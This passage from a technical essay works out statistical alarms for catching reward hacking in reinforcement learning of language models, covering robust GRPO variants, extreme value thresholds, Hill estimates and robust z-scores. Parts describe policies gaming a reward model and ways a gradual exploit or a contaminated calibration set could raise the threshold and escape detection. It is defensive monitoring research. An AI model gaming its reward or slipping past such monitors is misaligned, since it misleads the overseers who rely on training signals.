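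These transformations often make training safer, as clipping would have done in Kwa and colleagues' experiment with the word "the". But an alarm that receives only the clipped rewards gets little information about the tail. The best substitute is probably the share of rewards at the limit, which also rises when the policy improves.

A program can train safely on the transformed reward and log the original score for the alarm, which adds one number per rollout. The original score can't be reliably recovered later, because clipping can't be undone and undoing a squash takes more decimal places than many logs keep. For example, 0.99995 becomes 1.000 when rounded to three decimal places.

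It also matters whether the logged reward includes the KL penalty. In the standard PPO set-up, as Ono and colleagues describe it, each token's reward includes the penalty for that token, and the reward model's score is added at the last one. A "reward" in a training log may therefore be the score minus the penalty. In the earlier example of an output that rose from one in a million rollouts to 0.3% of them, the average penalty was negligible, but the penalty on that output was about 0.3 points. That is enough to obscure a half-point jump in the score, though not a 10-point one.

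### Heavy tails from pooling prompts

Raw rewards have a different problem. They can look heavy-tailed even without an exploit, because a batch pools rollouts on prompts whose rewards vary by different amounts. Suppose the policy has found no exploit and the rewards on every prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 on 90% of the prompts and 3 on the other 10%. The pooled rewards then have a kurtosis of about 19, as high as in the batch with three exploits. About five of 1,024 rollouts score above 5, whereas a single normal distribution with the same overall standard deviation would exceed 5 only about once in 800,000 rollouts.

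That pool still formally has a light tail, because it mixes only two normal distributions. If the spread varies continuously from prompt to prompt, the pool can have a true power-law tail. The Student t distribution, for example, is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances.

Prompts also differ in their average reward, because some are easier than others and a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. The entire upper tail of the pool may therefore come from a few prompts.

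Pooling rewards across prompts can hide an exploit as well as falsely suggest one. Li and colleagues saved the rewards that a reward model gave to answers to maths problems. Their standard deviation was 1.165 overall but only about 0.165 within a typical group. A 1-point lead over the other rollouts on the same prompt is therefore about six standard deviations within the group but less than one in the pool.

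Subtracting a baseline for each prompt removes the differences in level between prompts. This may require no extra samples. In Li and colleagues' maths runs, each training step used 192 of 7,500 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, so each problem recurred about every 39 steps, and the 16 rewards from its previous visit could serve as the baseline. However, if an exploit had already spread by that visit, the baseline would include it. Samples from the reference policy avoid this because they come from before training. But as the policy improves without exploits, most of its rewards rise above such a baseline, so an alarm would have to check whether the top of the distribution has moved away from the middle, rather than whether rewards are high.

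A baseline doesn't remove differences in spread, as the example with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3 shows. Dividing by the current group's standard deviation would, but it brings back the ceiling and magnifies noise on prompts where all rollouts score about the same. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about reward models, whose scores are noisy and often close together. With such scores, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers, but it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

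An alarm works better if the spread used to scale each reward comes from earlier rollouts on the same prompt. The exploit's reward then doesn't increase that spread, so the scaled reward has no ceiling. The spread estimate needs a minimum value, though, or small differences will look extreme on prompts whose earlier rewards were almost identical.

### Outlier-robust versions of GRPO

Several methods from 2026 change GRPO's formula so that one odd reward does less damage to training, and some of them also change what an alarm could monitor. Kim (2026) notes in *MC-GRPO* that a single high reward can pull the group mean above most of the other rewards. The rollouts below the mean then get negative advantages, so training discourages rollouts it should have reinforced.

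MC-GRPO subtracts the group median instead of the mean, and replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median. It also draws one extra rollout, so that the group has an odd number of members and one is the median. When Kim trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths, MC-GRPO raised accuracy from 78.9% to 83.5% with two rollouts per prompt, but made almost no difference with eight.

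Take nine rewards, the whole numbers from 1 to 8 and an exploit at 100:

| | GRPO | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.1 | 5 |
| Scale | 30.1 | 2 |
| Advantage of the exploit | 2.8 | 47.5 |
| Advantage of the best ordinary rollout | −0.2 | 1.5 |

MC-GRPO treats the best ordinary rollout correctly, and the advantages it computes can have a heavy tail, so an alarm could use them directly. But an advantage of 47.5 also makes the training algorithm reinforce the exploit very strongly.

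Li and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable as long as the formula subtracts a robust baseline and divides every result by one shared scale. As the outlier grows, either its advantage grows without limit or the differences among the other rollouts vanish. Their own method therefore adds a step. It takes each reward's distance u from a robust baseline and replaces it with

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

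which is close to u for small distances and never exceeds κ. In the stress test described above, this preserved 52% of the differences among the untouched rollouts, compared with 3.6% for standard normalisation. The price is that a distance of 20 and a distance of 1,000 become practically the same. An alarm should therefore use u itself, from before this step. Both papers judge their methods by performance on tasks such as maths, not by hack rates, so they are no evidence that robust advantages slow an exploit down.

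Robust scales can also create false extremes. If one rollout in nine passes a 0-or-1 grader, the median and the MAD are both zero. The formula in MC-GRPO then divides by a tiny constant meant only to prevent division by zero, which gives a legitimate success a very large advantage. *AGPO* (2026) uses groups of eight and tests the MAD and the interquartile range as replacements for the standard deviation, because estimates from so few rewards are noisy. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is also zero when only one rollout in nine passes.

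### Gradients and a precedent for false alarms

The gradient for a rollout is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. By Ono and colleagues' first-order approximation, one update changes a rollout's log-probability by

step size × advantage × (length of the log-probability gradient)²

With GRPO, the size of a rollout's gradient depends on its advantage, which has a ceiling, and on the gradient of its log-probability. The second factor tends to be larger for text that is improbable under the policy, so a large gradient may indicate that a rollout is unusual, but many unusual rollouts are harmless.

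Gradients are also awkward to monitor. Training programs normally average the loss over a batch before computing a gradient, so they never compute a separate gradient for each rollout. PPO and its relatives also limit how far one batch can change a probability. Li and colleagues point out that this limit sets the gradient of a rollout with a positive advantage to zero once the rollout has become sufficiently more likely, but a rollout with a negative advantage that has become more likely keeps its full gradient. The largest gradients may therefore belong to rollouts that training is discouraging.

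Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, provide the best evidence on how such an alarm would behave in ordinary training. They trained PPO policies on eight simulated control tasks, with 30 random seeds, and tracked the kurtosis of the gradient sizes in batches of 64. The gradients became steadily more heavy-tailed as training went on. On the first update after collecting new data, the advantages caused the heavy tails. When Garg and colleagues divided each gradient by its advantage, the result stayed light-tailed throughout training.

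The negative advantages became heavy-tailed, with more and more extreme values, while the positive ones stayed light-tailed. PPO estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, called a critic, and Garg and colleagues conclude that the critic overestimated the reward in situations where the policy then did badly. Limiting the negative advantages improved performance on five of the eight tasks.

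On later updates with the same data, PPO's likelihood ratios were a second cause. PPO multiplies each advantage by one of these ratios, which is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The ratios became heavy-tailed as the two policies diverged, and PPO's usual clipping largely offset the effect.

The study was about optimisation, not reward hacking, and the heavy tails it found can be explained without an exploit. An alarm based on gradient size, or on advantages regardless of sign, could easily have gone off in these runs, while one based only on the upper tail of the advantages probably would not have. The finding only partly applies to language models trained with GRPO, which uses likelihood ratios but has no critic to make this kind of mistake. The reported kurtosis values probably also understate the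 tails, because the kurtosis of a batch of 64 cannot exceed about 62.

### Whether the largest advantages belong to exploits

All of this assumes that exploiting rollouts get the largest advantages. Ono and colleagues built a small experiment in which this is true. The policy chooses among eight actions, each with six numerical features, and both the proxy reward and the true reward are weighted sums of these features. The first three features have a weight of 1 in both rewards. The other three have a weight of 0.4 in the proxy reward and −0.1 in the true reward.

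Three of the eight actions are good by both measures and three are bad by both. The remaining two use only the disputed features, so they lose a quarter of a point of true reward for every point of proxy reward they earn. They have the highest proxy advantages, but their true advantages are negative. Starting from equal probabilities, Dr.GRPO converged on these two actions and the true reward collapsed. The experiment used exact expected gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the collapse.

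The outcome follows from the weights Ono and colleagues chose, so it isn't evidence of how often real exploits score highest. It does show that the highest advantages need not be extreme. When two of eight values are high, the lower one can be at most 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so a test for outliers within the group might well miss both.

Ono and colleagues identify the two actions in another way, by asking how much the reward model would have to change before an action's advantage switched sign. For a reward model whose last step is a weighted sum of features, the answer is

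Δ = |advantage| / distance of the rollout's features from the group's average features

A large advantage normally means a large Δ. The two exploiting actions have a small Δ despite their large advantages because their features are so unusual. In a language model, the features come from the reward model's last layer, which the program has to compute anyway, and the measure added no noticeable time to a training step.

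The paper uses Δ to reduce or reverse the influence of doubtful rollouts, and this worked well on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger reward model stood in for true utility and compared the policy's summaries with human-written ones. Under Dr.GRPO, the policy's win rate peaked at 56% during training and fell to 21% by the end. With the Δ adjustment, it finished at 60%.

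Ono and colleagues did not test Δ as an alarm. An alarm would need to combine Δ with the advantage, since Δ is also small for every rollout whose advantage is close to zero. The suspicious rollouts would be those with a large advantage and a small Δ.

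## Setting an alarm threshold with extreme value theory

Once the rewards are on a suitable scale, the alarm needs a threshold above which it flags a rollout. Ordinary rewards should almost never reach this threshold, say once in 100,000 rollouts. A sample of 1,000 ordinary rewards probably contains none that high, so the threshold can't be read directly from the sample. A threshold calculated by assuming a normal distribution may be far too low if the real tail is heavier.

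Extreme value theory estimates such levels from the largest observations alone. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, statisticians used it to work out how high a dike must be for waves almost never to top it, as Siffer, Fouque and colleagues recount in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (2017). They built an automatic alarm on the same reasoning and tried it on network traffic, magnetic field measurements and share prices. They did not try it on rewards, but the procedure carries over:

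1. Collect calibration rewards believed to be free of exploits, for example from the reference policy, or from early training steps whose top-scoring rollouts somebody has read.
2. Choose a high threshold u, such as the 95th percentile. The rewards above it are the exceedances, and the amount by which each one passes u is its excess.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves for tails, to the excesses.
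4. Choose a small probability q and calculate the level z that an ordinary reward would pass with probability q.
5. Flag every later rollout whose reward is above z.

This method is called *peaks over threshold*. The value of q sets the false alarm rate. If q is 1 in 100,000 and each training step has 1,024 rollouts, an ordinary rollout would set off the alarm about once every 98 steps.

### Why one family of curves is enough

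Two limit theorems justify the third step. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does for the maximum of a sample what the central limit theorem does for its mean. Take the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, then shift and rescale it suitably as n grows. If the result settles into any non-trivial distribution, that distribution has, up to a shift and a rescaling, the form

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

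where ξ is the tail index. The original distribution affects the limit only through ξ.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns all the values above a threshold, which is more useful here because a sample has only one maximum. Under the same condition, as u moves towards the top of the distribution, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

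The scale σ measures the typical size of the excesses, and ξ is the same index as before. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975) uses this kind of result to estimate the chance of future extreme values, and notes that the condition holds for all common continuous distributions. The condition fails for a grader that gives only 0 or 1.

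The theorem also explains why the calibration rewards should contain no exploits. It describes what happens near the very top of a distribution. If a small cluster of exploits sits far above the ordinary rewards, the exploits make up the very top, while a threshold at the 95th percentile lies among the ordinary rewards. The excesses over that threshold then include both ordinary rewards and exploits, and a single generalised Pareto curve may fit neither group.

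In their basic form, both theorems assume independent draws from one distribution. Rollouts on the same prompt tend to score high or low together, so false alarms may come in clusters even if their long-run rate is correct.

### Choosing the threshold and fitting the curve

If u is too low, the excesses include ordinary values from the body of the distribution and bias the fit. If u is too high, few excesses remain and the fit becomes noisy. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Siffer and colleagues set u at the 98th percentile as a rule of thumb. They considered choosing it graphically with a mean excess plot, but found that method less stable and prone to absurd values.

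Zhou then checks the chosen threshold in two ways. A goodness-of-fit test must not reject the fitted curve, and ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points up or down. The toxicity scores for completions from one model, Mistral-Nemo, failed the first check at the 95th percentile. The estimate of ξ also depended heavily on the threshold. It was 1.21 for the top 5% of scores and −1.01 for the top 1%, because many scores were clustered just below their upper limit of 1.

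The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. Grimshaw's trick reduces this to a search over one number, the ratio ξ/σ, because for any fixed ratio the best ξ is the average of log(1 + (ξ/σ) · excess).

### An alarm level for one rollout in 100,000

Write p for the share of calibration rewards above u. The chance that an ordinary reward passes u + y is then p · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to q and solving for y gives the alarm level:

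z = u + (σ/ξ) · ((p/q)^ξ − 1), or z = u + σ · log(p/q) when ξ = 0

Suppose 5% of rewards exceed u, the scale is 0.5 and q is 1 in 100,000. The ratio p/q is then 5,000. If ξ is zero, the alarm level is u + 0.5 · log(5,000), or about u + 4.3. If ξ is 0.2, it is u + 2.5 · (5,000^0.2 − 1), or about u + 11.2.

| Tail index ξ | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | u + 2.0 |
| 0 | u + 4.3 |
| 0.1 | u + 6.7 |
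| 0.2 | u + 11.2 |

A fit to 50 exceedances could easily get ξ wrong by 0.2, which moves the alarm threshold z by about seven points. If the true ξ is 0 and the fit gives 0.2, an exploit that scores 8 points above u goes unnoticed. If the true ξ is 0.2 and the fit gives 0, ordinary rewards pass the threshold about once in 2,900 rollouts, or every third training step, and people would soon stop reading the alerts. An error in σ does less harm, because the distance from u to z is proportional to σ. When ξ is 0, overestimating σ by 10% raises the threshold by only 0.4 points.

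The sensitivity comes from extrapolation. A reward level exceeded by one rollout in 100,000 is a hundred times rarer than the rarest level that 1,000 calibration rewards can be expected to include. Raising q to 1 in 1,000 reduces the sensitivity. The alarm levels for ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.2 are then about u + 2.0 and u + 3.0, but each training step would produce about one false alarm.

Another option is to fix ξ at zero and estimate only σ, which is then the average excess. This seems defensible for many reward models, since Zhang and colleagues describe widely used ones as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. It would also remove the largest source of noise. But if the tail were heavier on the training prompts, false alarms would be frequent.

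### The Hill estimator

Researchers who want only the tail index often use the estimator that Hill (1975) proposed in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*. It assumes nothing about the distribution except that its upper tail follows a power law. Sort the rewards from largest to smallest, as X₁, X₂ and so on, choose a number k, and compute

H = average of log(Xᵢ / Xₖ₊₁) over the k largest rewards

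This works because under a power law, where the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), the logarithm of the ratio of an exceedance to the threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ. H is the average of k such logarithms.

Choosing k is difficult, and the usual aid is a Hill plot, which shows H for every k. Where the curve is flat, its height is the estimate. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, found that this works well mainly when the data follow a Pareto distribution or something very close to it. For 5,000 draws from a very heavy-tailed stable distribution, they considered it practically impossible to find the true index in the plot. They recommend also drawing the plot with a logarithmic axis for k, which gives more room to the most extreme values, and comparing the two. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized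 Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, report that choosing k by looking for a stable range is still common.

The Hill estimator H cannot be negative, because every ratio in the average is at least 1, so it is biased upwards when the true tail index is zero. For example, if 1,000 rewards are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose tail index is 0, the 51st largest is typically about 3.0, and the estimator gives about 0.26 when applied to the top 50. An estimate near 0.2, such as the one Kwa and colleagues got for Starling on random tokens, is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail.

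Adding five exploiting rollouts that score 30 each raises the reading with the top 50 rewards to about 0.46. The five exploits account for half of that reading, since each contributes log(30/3.1), or about 2.3, while a typical ordinary reward in the top 50 contributes about 0.25.

| Number of top rewards used (k) | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Hill reading, clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
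| Typical Hill reading, five exploits | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The estimator clearly reacts to the exploits, but its output makes a cluster look like a power law. The clean plot climbs steadily, which hints that no power law is present. With the exploits, the rewards consist of an exponential tail that ends around 7 or 8, a wide gap, and five identical values. Yet the estimates are nearly constant between k = 50 and k = 200, and anyone following the usual advice would read this as a power-law tail with an index of about 0.45.

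A simpler plot shows the difference, with the reward on one axis and the logarithm of the share of rewards above it on the other. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a power law gives a line that gradually flattens, and the cluster gives a flat stretch from about 8 to 30. Gui and colleagues recommend this kind of plot for the scores of incorrect responses, to find out how heavy the error's tail is.

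The Hill estimator uses ratios, so it also depends on the zero point of the rewards. Adding 10 to each of the clean exponential rewards lowers the estimate from 0.26 to about 0.07, and subtracting 2 raises it to about 0.60. This is a serious defect for a reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. Aban and Meerschaert derive a version that estimates the shift along with the index. The generalised Pareto fit avoids the problem because it uses only differences from u. The Hill estimator also cannot return negative values, but *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution* (Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan, 1989) extends it to tails of every type, including those with an upper limit.

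Peaks over threshold can also go wrong if the five exploits get into the calibration rewards. On the clean sample, a fit with ξ close to its true value of 0 puts the alarm level for one rollout in 100,000 at about 11.5, which is low enough to easily catch a later exploit scoring 30. With the five exploits included, the best-fitting ξ for the top 50 rewards is around 0.9, and the level rises to roughly 2,000. Fixing ξ at zero limits the increase, but the five large excesses still raise σ from 1 to about 3.6 and the level to about 34, just above the exploits' rewards. This kind of contamination affects thresholds based on medians much less.

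### Updating the threshold during training

A threshold calibrated before training can become outdated as the policy changes. Siffer and colleagues designed a version called SPOT, short for *streaming peaks over threshold*, which keeps updating its estimate. It starts with a fit to about 1,000 values and then treats each new value in one of three ways:

- If the value is above z, SPOT flags it and leaves it out of all later fits.
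- If it lies between u and z, SPOT adds its excess to the stored ones, refits the curve and recalculates z.
- If it is below u, SPOT only adds it to the count of observations, which affects the share p.

Siffer and colleagues first tested SPOT on normally distributed noise, where they knew the correct level. The estimate approached that level as more data came in, and final accuracy was about the same for calibration samples of 300 to 5,000 values. They then monitored real network traffic for attacks that send floods of connection requests. For each 50-millisecond window, SPOT received the share of packets that were such requests. With q at 1 in 10,000 and calibration data from the previous day, it caught 86% of the malicious traffic flows, with a false positive rate below 4%. That rate counts every flow in a flagged window, so it cannot be compared directly with q.

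SPOT would be fast enough for reinforcement learning. On a laptop, it took about a third of a millisecond per value, so a batch of 1,024 rewards would take less than half a second. Refitting can also wait until the end of each batch.

The main obstacle is that SPOT assumes a distribution that never changes, while training is meant to raise rewards. In the earlier example with ξ = 0 and a scale of 0.5, suppose the policy improves without an exploit and every reward rises by 2 points. The chance of exceeding the original alarm level then rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so false alarms would occur about every two steps instead of every 98. SPOT's updates would correct some of this, but slowly, because the share p is calculated from all observations since the start.

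The same updates could also hide an exploit that develops gradually. A policy may find a flaw that at first earns only slightly more reward than an honest answer, then exploit it further over many steps. Early exploiting rollouts that score between u and z enter the fit as ordinary data and raise z. By the time the exploit earns very high rewards, z may be too high to flag them.

Siffer and colleagues handle changing data with DSPOT (the D stands for drift), which subtracts a moving average of recent unflagged values from each new value and applies SPOT to the differences. The per-prompt baselines described earlier do much the same for rewards, with the advantage of comparing each rollout with others on the same prompt. Neither method corrects for changes in the spread of the rewards or the shape of their tail.

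In the test on magnetic field data from a satellite, the signal had large upward peaks for the first 8,000 minutes. After that the peaks pointed mostly downwards, but the upper alarm level stayed high because DSPOT still had the old peaks in memory. A training run could produce the same problem. Early on, a policy's answers may range from terrible to excellent, and later most may be fairly good. If the large early excesses remain in the fit, the alarm becomes least sensitive late in training, when optimisation has had the most time to find exploits. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks, but a short memory makes the fit noisier and lets the threshold rise faster in response to a slowly growing exploit.

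A sudden, legitimate improvement can cause the opposite problem, repeated false alarms, because DSPOT leaves flagged values out of its moving average. If the policy learns a skill that lifts nearly all its rewards above the alarm level at once, the average stops moving and the alarm keeps going off until someone recalibrates it. For a training run, it may therefore be better to recalibrate at fixed intervals, using recent rewards after a person has checked the highest-scoring outputs.

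### A tail index for each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* uses its tail index for each prompt to prevent reward hacking rather than to detect it. The larger the index, the more cautiously the method selects among the N responses. It works without labels for which responses are truly good.

The index, κ, depends on the gaps between the rewards and their ceiling of 1. The program applies the Hill formula to the inverse gaps of the top √N responses and then sets

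α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median index over many prompts. Finally, it picks a response at random, with weights that depend on the reward r and a temperature λ:

weight = (1 + (α − 1) · r/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

When α is close to 1, the weight is nearly e^(r/λ), so the top-scoring responses dominate, whereas at α = 2 the weight rises only linearly with the reward. At λ = 0.1, a response with reward 1.0 is about 150 times as likely to be picked as one with reward 0.5 if α is near 1, about 2.9 times as likely if α is 1.5, and about 1.8 times as likely if α is 2.

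The experiments covered grade-school maths, competition maths and multiple-choice science questions, with three policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. As N increased, up to 1,024, best-of-N selection typically raised accuracy at first and then lowered it while the proxy reward continued to climb. The fixed linear weighting avoided this decline but stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* reached higher accuracy than the linear weighting without the later decline. It beat all the alternatives in some combinations of policy, reward model and task, but only matched best-of-N or the linear weighting in others. The pattern was similar on open-ended instructions, where another reward model stood in for true utility.

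These results say little about unbounded heavy tails, because "heavy" has a different meaning in *Best-of-Tails*. The model behind κ is

P(1 − reward ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ)

so a large κ means that many scores lie close to the ceiling. At κ = 3, about 46% of responses have a reward above 0.9. At κ = 1 it is 10%, and at κ = 0.5 it is 1%. In the usual terms, the tail index is ξ = −κ, so the "heaviest" tails in the paper are the ones that end most abruptly. An unbounded heavy tail is a different thing, in which a few rewards are enormous and the rest are ordinary.

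A large κ would make a poor alarm for exploits. Many scores crowding against a ceiling is a reason for caution, since the reward model may no longer be able to tell good responses from excellent ones, but an easy question that the policy nearly always answers correctly would produce the same crowding. A large κ also compares a prompt only with other prompts. Because κ₀ is a median, half of the prompts get an α above 1.5 even if the reward model is reliable on all of them.

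The paper warns that the estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 responses. At N = 50, the formula uses the top seven responses. It would use four in a GRPO group of 16 and only two in a group of eight. The paper also describes the formula for α as a heuristic and says that the settings need validation. The Hill formula also divides by zero when a response gets exactly the maximum reward.

Another stated limit is that rewards with several peaks can mislead the estimate. This may affect many prompts, since *Sample, Don't Search* found two-peaked rewards on the maths questions it examined. Suppose 20 of 1,024 responses score 0.95 and the others score 0.6. The formula uses the top 32, of which 20 have a gap of 0.05 and 12 have a gap of 0.4, so κ is (20/32) · log(8), or about 1.3. If 200 responses score 0.95 instead, the top 32 all have the same gap and κ falls to zero. If the high scores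 came from an exploit, the method would select cautiously while the exploit was rare and aggressively once it was common.

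## Robust statistics for spotting a few extreme rollouts

Peaks over threshold needs calibration rewards without exploits, because even a few exploits can push the alarm level far too high. Robust statistics don't need a clean sample, because they describe the majority of the data in a way that a few extreme values barely change. They then measure how far each value is from that majority.

### Masking in a group of ten

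Take ten rollouts on one prompt with these rewards, the last two from an exploit:

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 10, 10

The ordinary z-score of a reward is its distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Here the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so each exploit has a z-score of (10 − 2.8)/3.6 = 2.0. The common rule of flagging z-scores above 3 would miss both.

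The two exploits raise the mean and inflate the standard deviation so much that neither looks unusual, an effect statisticians call *masking*. If you delete one of them, the z-score of the other rises to 2.8. By the same formula that limits group-normalised advantages, an exploit's z-score stays below 3 at any hack rate above 10%, however high the exploit scores.

The robust z-score replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

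robust z = (reward − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data are normal. The median of the ten rewards is 1.05. The distances from the median are 0.05 four times, 0.15 three times, 0.25 once and 8.95 twice, so the MAD is 0.15 and the denominator is 1.4826 × 0.15, or 0.222. Each exploit has a robust z-score of 8.95/0.222, or about 40, while the ordinary rollout with the highest reward has a score of about 0.7.

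Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, test a very similar sample of eight values between 2.1 and 2.6, plus 8.2 and 8.3. Even a formal test for a single outlier finds none, because the test statistic is 1.91, below the critical value of 2.29. Once they remove the 8.3 by hand, the same test finds the 8.2. An improved version of the test repeatedly computes the statistic for the most extreme value and then removes that value. It flags every value up to the last significant step. This version finds both outliers, but the user has to set the maximum number of outliers in advance.

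Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a cutoff of 3.5 for the robust z-score, based on simulated samples of 10 to 40 values. This cutoff is too low for a large batch. With 1,024 normally distributed rewards, it would produce a false alarm about once every four training steps. A cutoff of 4.5 reduces this to about once every 290 steps.

### Breakdown points

The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives it as 0% for the mean and standard deviation in large samples, since replacing a single value is enough. It is about 50% for the median and the MAD, which is the best possible, and 25% for the interquartile range.

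A trimmed mean falls between the mean and the median in robustness. It drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest, so its breakdown point is roughly the share dropped at each end. Dropping two of the ten rewards at each end gives 1.05, the same as the median. If a third rollout used the exploit and scored 10 instead of 1.2, one reward of 10 would remain after trimming and the trimmed mean would rise to 2.5.

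Robust estimates of spread are less precise than the standard deviation on normal data. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) puts the efficiency of the MAD on such data at about 0.37, so a MAD from 1,024 rewards is about as precise as a standard deviation from 380. That loss hardly matters for a batch, but a MAD from a group of 16 is only about as precise as a standard deviation from six rewards. Iglewicz and Hoaglin also describe a *biweight* estimate of spread, which gives values less weight the further they lie from the median. In samples of 20, it kept about 86% efficiency both on normal data and when one value came from a much wider distribution. With that one value included, the standard deviation's efficiency fell to 11%.

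The effect of masking depends on how far the exploit has spread. The next table uses the batch of 1,024 from the start, where ordinary rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and exploiting rollouts score 10.

| Hack rate | 0.3% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary z-score of an exploit | 8.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Robust z-score of an exploit | 10.0 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

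With three exploits in the batch, the ordinary z-score works nearly as well as the robust one. The robust version is more useful in small groups, where two exploits can be a fifth of the data, and in batches where the exploit has already spread. But it fails at a lower hack rate than its breakdown point suggests. At a hack rate of 40%, the MAD is still finite but has nearly tripled, so the exploits score below the 3.5 cutoff.

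How well a robust baseline works also depends on whether the exploits are concentrated on a few prompts. Li and colleagues simulated 128 values in eight blocks, raised 16 of the values by 8 points, and tried to recover the original center. When every block contained two raised values, the median of the block averages was off by about 1.0, no better than the plain mean. When all 16 were in one block, it was off by only about 0.12. If the blocks are prompts, the median of the prompt averages is a good baseline when one prompt has a flawed grader, but it would be useless as the alarm because it barely responds to that prompt.

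### When the robust z-score fails

The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the rewards are equal, which happens with 0-or-1 graders and often with judges that give whole-number scores. The interquartile range can still be positive in these cases, for example when 60% of the rollouts score 0 and the others get partial credit. Setting a minimum value for the spread is another option, but the alarm then depends on the minimum chosen.

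Skewed rewards cause false alarms. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which uses battery data, warns that the factor 1.4826 can mislead on asymmetric data. For example, exponential rewards with mean 1 have a median of 0.69 and a MAD of 0.48, which puts the 3.5 cutoff at a reward of 3.2. About 4% of ordinary rollouts score higher than that, or about 42 in a batch of 1,024.

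Tukey's boxplot rule has the same problem. It flags rewards above a *fence* at Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles, and it would flag 49 of the 1,024 exponential rewards. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend a fence that adjusts for skewness. The adjustment uses the *medcouple* M. For each pair of one value above the median and one below, take their distances a and b from the median and compute (a − b)/(a + b). M is the median of these numbers over all pairs. It is 0 for symmetric data and positive when the upper side is longer, and in that case the upper fence becomes

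Q₃ + 1.5 · e^(3M) · (Q₃ − Q₁)

For the exponential distribution, M is exactly 1/3, which moves the fence from 3.0 to 5.9, and only about three ordinary rollouts in 1,024 exceed it. A few exploits don't distort the adjustment. In the group of ten, M is 0 despite the two rewards of 10.

Three false alarms per step would still be too many, so a threshold from extreme value theory is probably better when rewards are strongly skewed. The reward models in the earlier measurements mostly had their long tail on the low side, where it interferes less with an alarm triggered only by high scores.

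The third failure cannot be fixed using data from the batch alone. Once more than half of the rollouts use the exploit, which takes only five in a group of eight, the median is the exploit's reward. For example, if six of ten rollouts use the exploit and score 10, the median is 10, the MAD is 0, and the four that don't use it are the outliers.

Freezing the median and MAD from early training fixes this. In the example, a reward of 10 then has a robust z-score of 40 whether two rollouts get it or all ten do. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also uses a fixed baseline. It measures how far each response lies, in the reward model's latent space, from the distribution of responses before reinforcement learning. A summary of these distances tracked the emergence of reward hacking during training. The distance uses an ordinary mean and covariance, which is fine if the baseline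 contains no exploits.

A frozen center becomes outdated as the policy improves, so one compromise is to freeze only the spread and let the center follow the current median. But this fails again once most rollouts use the exploit.

### Which tail measures to log

A training program can also log a few numbers per step that summarize the upper tail, instead of scoring each rollout. Here is how the common ones respond as an exploit spreads through the same batch of 1,024:

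| Hack rate | 0% | 0.3% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum minus median | 3.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 0 |
| (99th percentile − median) / (90th percentile − median) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 1.0 | undefined |
| Mean of the top 1% | 2.7 | 5.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Kurtosis | 3.0 | 19 | 13 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Variance | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 24.4 |
| Dip test finds two peaks | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

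The maximum minus the median reacts to a single exploit, but also to a single grader error. It also grows with batch size. For clean, normally distributed rewards, making the batch 16 times larger raises it from 3.2 to about 4.0 standard deviations.

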